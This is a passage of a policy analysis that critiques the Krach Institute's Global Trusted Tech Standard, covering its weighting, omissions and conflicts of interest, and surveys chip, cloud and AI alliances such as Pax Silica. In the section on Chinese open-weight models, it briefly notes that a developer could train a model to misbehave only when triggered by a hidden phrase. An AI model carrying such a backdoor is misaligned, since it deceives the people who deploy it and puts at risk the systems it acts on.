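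The institute counts 21 "democratic jurisdictions" in the standard. These are presumably the countries whose laws the flags compare, but the September method doesn't name them or give criteria for including them. At least 39 of the 60 countries that the institute claims for the Clean Network must be missing. Countries no longer get a label, but someone has still drawn up a list of democracies, and a company based outside the 21 can't tell what its home country's absence means for its evaluation.

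The flags may also be lenient toward democracies. Australia's 2022 law on taking control of companies would lead to a disclosure at most, unless one of the scored criteria covers it.

### The score

The Global Trusted Tech Standard scores a company on seventeen criteria grouped into four pillars, each with a fixed weight. The institute has published the weights but no formula for combining them, so the following example assumes a simple weighted average. The company and its pillar scores are invented.

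| Pillar | Weight | Pillar score (invented) | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology governance | 35% | 80 | 28.0 |
| Legal and regulatory | 25% | 70 | 17.5 |
| Transparency | 25% | 50 | 12.5 |
| Security and responsibility | 15% | 90 | 13.5 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **71.5** |

The total does not show the company's poor result on transparency. Another company with 71.5 on every pillar would get the same total, and a buyer worried about undisclosed data practices should prefer that company.

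In a weighted average, strength in one pillar makes up for weakness in another at a fixed rate. A point of technology governance adds 0.35 to the total and a point of security adds 0.15, so a company that gains 6 points on governance can lose 14 on security and keep the same total. A company with 100 on the first three pillars and 0 on security would still score 85. A red line might apply to that company, but the red lines depend on official action against a company, and shipping insecure code alone rarely prompts such action.

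An average score is good enough for an investor who wants a rough ranking of forty companies, but not for a hospital choosing a network supplier, because the supplier's good corporate governance won't help the hospital when the network goes down.

One remedy is a floor, such as a rule that no company scoring below 50 on any pillar can reach the top band. Another is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the pillar scores instead of adding them, so a very low score pulls the total down more. The company in the table would drop only from 71.5 to 70, while a company with three perfect pillars and 10 on security would fall from 86.5 to 71. The institute may have built a floor into its bands, but the September method doesn't give the bands' cutoffs or explain what each band means.

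It also doesn't explain the weights. Security seems to have become a lower priority during the design, since "secure-by-design engineering" was the first item in the first pillar in October 2025 and security now shares the smallest pillar with "responsibility". One defence is that buyers can already get evidence on security from audits and product certificates, while evidence on governance is harder to find. That is reasonable as long as buyers understand that the score is a weak guide to security, but they would not guess this from the name "Trusted Tech Score".

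### What the criteria leave out

The institute has not named its method's 17 criteria, so the pillar titles and earlier announcements are the best guide to which of the Doctrine's ten principles it measures. Transparency has its own pillar, the rule of law presumably belongs under "legal and regulatory", and human control probably comes under technology governance. Privacy and intellectual property were among the requirements in both 2024 and 2025, so they are very likely still included. The forced-labour red line covers part of human rights.

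The other principles are harder to find. Environmental standards were on the 2024 list but not the 2025 one, and "responsibility" is the only wording in the pillar titles that might refer to them. Scientific values have no obvious place, and national sovereignty seems to matter mainly through the flags. Advancing freedom seems hard to score. The principle requires a "low expectation of harm", yet the 15 sectors include hypersonics and directed energy, where many products are weapons. An evaluator could consider who buys them and for what purpose, but that would require a judgement about foreign policy.

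Dependence is a more serious omission. The institute's own definition of trusted technology requires interdependence that the customer can contest, but none of the pillar titles mentions it. Dependence would also be hard to capture in a single score per company because it varies by customer. A large bank may be able to leave a cloud provider within a year, while a small ministry with all its records on the same service may not be able to leave at all.

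It is similarly unclear whether the standard detects the risk of harmful orders from a supplier's own government, because that depends on what "legal and regulatory" means. The pillar addresses this risk if it covers what the home country's law lets the government demand. But if it covers only whether the company obeys the law, an obedient company in an authoritarian state could do well on it, even though its obedience is what puts foreign buyers at risk.

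### Public evidence

The institute says 90 per cent is "verifiable from public sources alone", presumably meaning 90 per cent of the 25 criteria and red lines. That would be 22.5, so the figure must be rounded or refer to something else.

With public evidence, outsiders could repeat an evaluation and challenge it, and the institute could score a company that refuses to cooperate. Public evidence also helps explain how the institute can promise a typical turnaround of four to six weeks. Examining a company's code is much harder, and Britain's inspection of Huawei's took years.

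However, public documents mostly show what a company has promised and what others have caught it doing. They would have been little help in assessing Crypto AG, whose real owners were secret. Evaluations from public sources also favour companies that publish a lot. A big American cloud provider has staff to write privacy policies, supply-chain statements and reports on government data requests. A start-up in Nairobi may treat its customers' data just as well but have published almost nothing that demonstrates it. Obiageli Ezekwesili, a former Nigerian minister on the standard's Board of Governors, wants it to reward African innovators "equitably". To do that, the institute would need some way to distinguish companies that withhold information from those that are too small to publish much.

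Repeating an evaluation also requires knowing the criteria. Until the institute publishes them, an outsider can look up the same documents but cannot know how many points each one earns.

### Author and evaluator

The institute co-founded the commission that wrote the Doctrine, developed the standard from it, and now carries out the evaluations. Other fields usually separate these jobs. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, writes standards but leaves certification to outside bodies, so a certifier can't loosen a rule to suit a client.

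The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy could also be asked to score its own partners. In November 2025 it listed Anthropic, AWS, Boeing, Ericsson, Google, Intel and Qualcomm among the companies that support its mission, but did not say whether they give it money. This does not show that the institute would favour them, but a high score for Ericsson would be more convincing from an organisation that did not have Ericsson as a partner.

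The main safeguard is the Board of Governors, which has 19 members from nine countries and is chaired by Audrey Tang. The Board has to approve every change to the criteria, weights and bands, so the institute's staff can't adjust the formula on their own when a partner does badly. This approval power is less of a safeguard for individual scores, where an evaluator has to decide whether a company's transparency deserves 50 or 70. The institute has described no role for the Board in those decisions and no procedure for appeals. Some Board members also work for companies in the sectors the standard covers. Yasmin Green runs Google's Jigsaw, Takashi Oda is a director at the Japanese telecoms group NTT, and Tom Sonderman heads the American chipmaker SkyWater. Their knowledge of the industry is valuable, but the published method doesn't require them to step aside when the Board votes on a change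 that affects their employers.

Baldoni and Khodorkovsky, one a Board member and the other an adviser to Krach, present the xGTT Standard as "one emerging answer" to the need for a measure of trust. It only partly meets their own conditions of openness, contestability and independent assessment. The weights are public and much of the evidence should be too, but the published method leaves out the criteria. A company has no stated way to contest its result, and the organization that wrote the standard also does the assessing. Even the companies in the Trusted Tech Alliance list independent assessment among their principles, according to Total Telecom's *Global tech giants combine to create trusted tech alliance*.

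The institute could easily fix most of these problems by publishing the criteria and bands, printing the four pillar scores next to the total, and disclosing on the score card whether the company is a partner. Having outside auditors do the scoring would take longer but make the biggest difference.

### Endorsements and use

The title of the launch announcement refers to "the Backing of Dozens of Visionary Leaders" (Krach Institute). The September page quotes nine people, four of whom (Tang, Baldoni, Green and Ezekwesili) sit on the standard's Board.

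Most of the others also have ties to the institute. Joe Stockunas is president of the American arm of SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, which already described itself as a partner in 2025. Pavlo Frolov and Diana Stoica belong to the Trusted Tech Caucuses in the Ukrainian and Romanian parliaments. The institute helped launch the Romanian caucus, and its *Global Trusted Tech Network* mentions a memorandum with Ukraine. Ylli Bajraktari heads the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, and has no obvious formal tie to the institute.

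The ninth endorser, Gila Gamliel, is Israel's innovation minister, so her endorsement comes closest to one from a government. She calls the standard "an important tool" for democracies, which doesn't commit Israel to using it.

The institute says on its website that governments "use xGTT" to align policy and procurement, but it gives no example of a government, tender or purchasing rule. No company's score appears to be public either, but it is early to expect one, because an evaluation that began on launch day and took the usual four to six weeks would still be under way in early December 2026.

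The harder problem is that evaluation is voluntary. The first applicants will probably be companies that expect to do well, and the suppliers that buyers most need to know about have little reason to apply. The institute could score those suppliers from public sources, but it has not announced any plan to do so.

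## Chips, cloud, AI and the call for alliances of democracies

The Global Trusted Tech Standard applies the same four pillars to a chip maker, a cloud provider and an AI company, although customers depend on them in different ways. A chip keeps working whatever happens to its maker. A cloud provider holds its customers' data and can cut off the service at any time. An AI model can resemble a chip or a cloud service, depending on whether the customer downloads it or rents access.

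### Chips

In May 2020 the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced a $12 billion plant in Arizona. The Commission's report, published by the Krach Institute, says Krach "designed and executed" the agreement when America "did not possess a single fab [chip factory] on its shores". The claim about fabs is wrong, since Intel had been making chips in Arizona for decades. But the country did lack a factory that made the most advanced chips to other companies' designs.

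Krach was the State Department's senior economic official, so he plausibly played a large role in the deal. But the In Business Phoenix article *TSMC Intends to Expand Its Investment in the U.S. to $165 Billion* quotes TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, crediting "President Trump's vision and support" for the 2020 decision. Wei has good reason to flatter the president, though, because he has plants to build.

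TSMC now puts its Arizona investment at $265 billion, and its first fab there has been in volume production since late 2024. The latest $100 billion, announced in July 2026, would bring the total to ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). Much of this is still a plan, and TSMC declined to tell Tom's Hardware when it would spend the new money.

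Trust explains little of the growth. TSMC cites strong demand from American customers. Washington also agreed in 2026 to cut its tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent, and Taiwan promised around $250 billion of investment in return, including TSMC's spending (Fortune, 2026).

TSMC would probably have passed a test of trustworthiness in 2020, since it comes from a democracy with independent courts. The danger is that most of its advanced fabs are in Taiwan, which China claims and could blockade. Moving production to Arizona reduces that danger but doesn't make TSMC any more trustworthy, so the institute's policy on chips is mainly about where the factories are.

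The Commission also worries that a Chinese factory could hide a "kill switch" in a circuit board. The Krach Institute's *Findings and Five Imperatives* says "It is not fantasy" and cites a 2018 Bloomberg report that Chinese operatives had slipped extra chips onto Super Micro's server boards. Super Micro, Apple and Amazon denied the story. Even if the story was true, a check on Super Micro's home country would have found nothing wrong, because the company is Californian.

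### Cloud

The Clean Network's rule for cloud services dates from August 2020. Secretary of State Pompeo said the United States would keep citizens' most sensitive personal data and companies' most valuable intellectual property, including COVID-19 vaccine research, off cloud systems that foreign adversaries could reach through firms such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

The argument for judging the supplier is strongest for cloud services, because the provider runs the machines. Customers can encrypt their files and keep the keys, but the provider can then do little with the data except store it, and encryption doesn't protect customers from a shutdown of the service.

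Many Europeans apply the same argument to American providers. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when the servers are in Frankfurt. A provider can challenge such an order in court, which is an advantage over China. Courts protect less well against sanctions, because a president can impose them quickly and American companies have to obey.

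In November 2025 France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin and set up a task force to define the term, according to *TransatlanTech Insider* (2025), a newsletter from the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a think tank. The European Commission followed in 2026 with a Technological Sovereignty Package covering chips, AI, cloud and open-source software, as CADE's *EU joins Pax Silica declaration on AI and chip supply chains* reports. The US government uses "sovereignty" differently. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) offers allies "sovereign AI technologies" from America, apparently treating the purchase of American products as a way to become sovereign, though these are the products that worry Europeans.

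### AI: control, regulation and concentration

The Commission wants human oversight of AI, because without it technology could be "unpredictable, harmful, or misaligned with ethics and the law". It also warns that over-regulation "in the early stages of AI development" might cause free countries to lose their lead. Both positions are reasonable, but the Commission doesn't say which rules would go too far or who should check that humans are in control, so a developer could agree with all of it without ever submitting to an outside test.

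The Commission wrote this in 2024. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (the most capable models) and for a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some of the institute's natural allies therefore want firmer rules than its Commission seemed comfortable with.

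In a Newsweek article about who will own AI, Baldoni and Khodorkovsky fear two outcomes. A handful of models could absorb most of the value, and they quote Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on "a few models that eat everything they see". Or each country could build its own closed and inferior system, which Jacob Helberg, who now holds Krach's old post at the State Department, says would set that country back. Both men have an interest in this because Nadella's company rents out the computers that other firms' models run on, and Helberg's government wants to export American AI.

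Baldoni and Khodorkovsky prefer many independent organisations that work across shared infrastructure but keep their own knowledge. They point out that the United States never built a 5G champion and relied on its allies' equipment, which is a good example of a powerful country living with dependence. But Washington could choose between Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung, each from a different country. Most of the leading AI and cloud companies outside China are American, so a European government that falls out with Washington can't simply switch to another ally's supplier.

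### Open-weight models from China

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of some of their models. Weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with enough hardware can download these open-weight models and run them without contacting the developer again.

Suppose a hospital runs a Chinese AI model on a machine with no internet connection. Neither the developer nor the Chinese government can see the patients' records, change the model or switch it off. Most of the case for examining the supplier was based on their ability to do these things.

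Some risks remain in the weights. Training may have taught the model to avoid subjects that Beijing censors. A developer could also have trained it to misbehave only when its input contains a certain phrase, and there is no reliable way to find such a backdoor by inspecting them. The damage would be limited if the model drafts letters for a doctor to check, but could be serious if the hospital lets it write and run code on its network.

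The institute's definition rules out the Chinese model for both jobs because of its origin. The scoring standard has a similar problem because it assesses companies rather than how their products are used. The United States put the Chinese developer Zhipu on an export-control list in January 2025, which would presumably cross one of the standard's red lines. A bank that runs Zhipu's downloadable model offline would then get the same warning as one that sends customer data to Zhipu's servers.

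Buyers should therefore assess how an open-weight model will be used as well as who developed it. The institute could remain suspicious of Chinese apps and hosted services, where the cloud argument applies in full, and still accept a downloaded model for limited work on an isolated machine.

The US government can also label American companies as risks. In February 2026 the Pentagon was considering whether to declare the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation it normally reserves for Chinese companies, according to GMF's *TransatlanTech Insider* (2026). The dispute with Anthropic, which is one of the institute's partners, seemed to be about limits on how the military could use AI. If the Pentagon applied the label for that reason, a foreign buyer would learn very little from it about whether Anthropic's models are safe to use.

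### Five priorities, six areas, three stages

The Commission thinks democracies need to coordinate, and in 2024 it set five priorities for the next one to five years:

- **Education and research:** teach diplomats and executives about technology, and train more scientists and engineers.
- **Standards:** get companies and governments to take a bigger part in the bodies that write technical standards.
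- **Supply chains and infrastructure:** use taxes, permits and regulation to draw production into trusted countries.
- **Capital markets:** stop investors from financing untrusted technology.
- **Company boards:** have directors treat ties to China as a business risk and prepare for a break.

Capital markets are the most unusual item, because a pension fund can support a company whose products its members would never buy. The Commission says about 5,000 Chinese companies are listed on American exchanges, but that can't be right for the main exchanges. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, counted 265 on the three largest in January 2024. Roger Robinson, the institute's commissioner for capital markets, used to chair the review commission.

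The April 2026 white paper has six policy areas instead: research protection, industrial innovation, resilient supply chains, policy alignment, governance, and adoption. Investors and boards no longer have their own headings. The main addition is public procurement, under adoption. This is probably the most practical idea on either list, because a government that buys cloud services for all its hospitals can create a market for trusted suppliers without banning the others.

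Baldoni and colleagues propose joining these efforts through democratic coupling because, they argue, no single democracy can dominate every layer of technology. The Krach Institute summarises the proposal in three stages. Countries first align strategically on standards and policy, then cooperate operationally in research, procurement and the screening of foreign investments, and eventually invest jointly in critical technologies and infrastructure.

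Each stage is harder than the one before. Italy and the United States could agree fairly easily on what makes a cloud service trusted. To coordinate procurement, Italy might have to accept an American verdict on a supplier it likes, and an Italian company might lose a contract. If they built a chip plant together, they would have to decide where to put it and who gets the chips in a shortage. Baldoni and Khodorkovsky hope that partners can pool their resources "without renegotiating trust at every transaction". But agreeing on values won't settle who gets the chips, which is where negotiations between friendly governments usually get stuck.

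### The institute's own network

The Krach Institute launched the Global Trusted Tech Network in November 2025 to bring together governments, companies, universities and individuals. It says 18 countries take part "directly", but does not name them or explain what participation involves. Members are supposed to align with seven Principles of Trusted Tech Diplomacy, but principles as broad as "Play to Win" and "Rally and Unify Allies" would be hard to break.

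When the network began, Kenya, Romania and Israel each had a Trusted Tech Caucus, a cross-party group of legislators who promote the institute's approach. These caucuses could turn the institute's ideas into law, but the institute doesn't credit any of them with a law yet.

The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy may have more influence through its training. It lists the US State and Commerce Departments among the users of its online school, the Tech Diplomacy Academy. Those departments run American technology diplomacy and export controls, but the institute doesn't say how many of their officials have taken a course.

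The US–Italy Trusted Tech Dialogue, held at the Italian embassy in Washington in April 2026, centred on the white paper. Its organisers wanted to move "beyond policy discussion toward concrete industrial cooperation", but Decode39 describes only panels and fireside chats, with no agreement. Baldoni, one of the paper's three authors, advises the Italian ambassador on technology, so the embassy was not entirely an outside audience.

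### Pax Silica and the Trusted Tech Alliance

Two much larger groups have similar aims.

| | Global Trusted Tech Network | Pax Silica | Trusted Tech Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Krach Institute | US State Department | Technology companies |
| Launched | November 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
| Members | 18 countries by its own count, plus companies and others | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan by mid-2026 | 15 companies from 10 countries at launch |
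| Commitment | Seven broad principles | Non-binding declarations | Five principles for company conduct |

Helberg launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). It covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The EU signed its declaration in June 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced.

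That month 35 governments also signed a separate statement on AI. The text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, supports "pro-innovation regulation", joint research, cross-border investment and joint exports of AI systems. It favours trusted models, "both open and closed-source", but gives no test for which to trust. It doesn't mention China or democracy. Not all the signatories are democracies. They include Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, as Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports.

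On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration. They promised to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and plan five working groups, including one on supply chains and one on AI security, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). In the terms of democratic coupling, the declaration is strategic alignment with some preparation for operational cooperation.

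There isn't much joint investment yet. Jeffrey Bean of ORF America, a Washington think tank, is sympathetic to Pax Silica, but in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* he found few tangible results by the summer of 2026. He lists a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot in Panama to track chips and minerals through ports. The largest project is an industrial hub in the Philippines. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* that more than 70 organisations have joined a network against the hub, and that activists say it would strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

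The Trusted Tech Alliance has companies, not countries, as members. They promise good governance, secure development, independent assessment, supply-chain oversight and respect for the law "regardless of a supplier's nationality" (Trusted Tech Alliance, 2026). The founders include Jio from India and the African company Cassava, but no Chinese firm. The first serious application from a Chinese firm would test whether the alliance disregards nationality in practice.

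The institute's documented influence is limited to the caucuses, the training and the white paper's use at the embassy. Neither the 35-nation statement nor the Trusted Tech Alliance's launch announcement mentions the institute, and Baldoni and Khodorkovsky don't claim credit for either group in their Newsweek article. There are some links. Helberg has Krach's old job, and Anthropic, AWS, Ericsson and Google support the institute and also belong to the alliance, in Google's case through its cloud business. The language of trusted partners is also much the same, but governments and companies had already been talking about trusted suppliers for years.

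### Can allies rely on Washington?

Joining a coalition like this means depending more on the other members, above all the United States, and many allies are wary of that. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU countries objected to vague definitions in the San Francisco text and to risks for their freedom to regulate. Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026) reports that France has described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe". Tao writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in highlighting the dispute, but he took the remark from Euronews.

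Most European governments are hedging by buying from America while building an alternative. The EU joined Pax Silica within weeks of the sovereignty package. On 2 December 2026, the French presidency announced a public-private programme for sovereign European AI research, on the same day as the Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). This is a sensible way to reduce the risk, and it is close to what the institute advises everyone to do about China.

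American chip policy gives allies another reason for caution. In April 2025 Washington stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and that summer it let sales resume. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Helberg launched Pax Silica four days later.

Washington tightened its technology controls again in November 2026, just before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), the two sides then promised more cooperation on AI. The dispute over AI chips remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

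There may be a case for each of these decisions, but together they make it hard for an ally to plan. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* notes that the Netherlands and Japan had aligned their export controls with Washington's. Their companies gave up Chinese customers on the understanding that advanced chip technology was too dangerous to sell, and Washington then took a share of the proceeds from selling it. The Krach Institute's own Commission had advised democracies to stifle such transfers.

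Other countries would prefer not to choose a side. India and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration but also belong to BRICS, which includes China and Russia. Indonesia, another BRICS member, is part of the plans for the second phase of the port-tracking project, although it had not joined Pax Silica when Bean wrote. Non-binding declarations let these countries avoid choosing, but coordinated procurement would eventually require a government to turn down a cheaper Chinese bid, and some of the current signatories would probably leave at that point. The Commission's best answer is its principle that members should show partners the benefits of trusted technology "rather than merely opposing untrusted alternatives", which for Indonesia means offering a competitive price and decent financing.

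The institute answers the doubts about America with the idea of trusted interdependence. Baldoni and Khodorkovsky argue that a country's sovereignty will depend more on having technology and partners it can trust than on owning everything itself. They are right that few countries can afford to build every layer of AI themselves, and a poor national system could leave a country weaker than a good foreign one. Helberg made a similar promise when India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, saying that its members rejected "weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times, *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*, 2026).

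But trust in a much stronger partner needs to be backed by guarantees. A European ministry that uses an American cloud could have a contractual right to move its data elsewhere, a local operator able to keep the service running through a dispute, and a long notice period before any cutoff. Governments could also promise not to use technology exports as leverage against one another, with an arbitrator to hear complaints. The 35-nation statement contains none of these guarantees. They would require Washington to accept limits on its own power, and so far it has mostly asked its partners to accept limits on China's.
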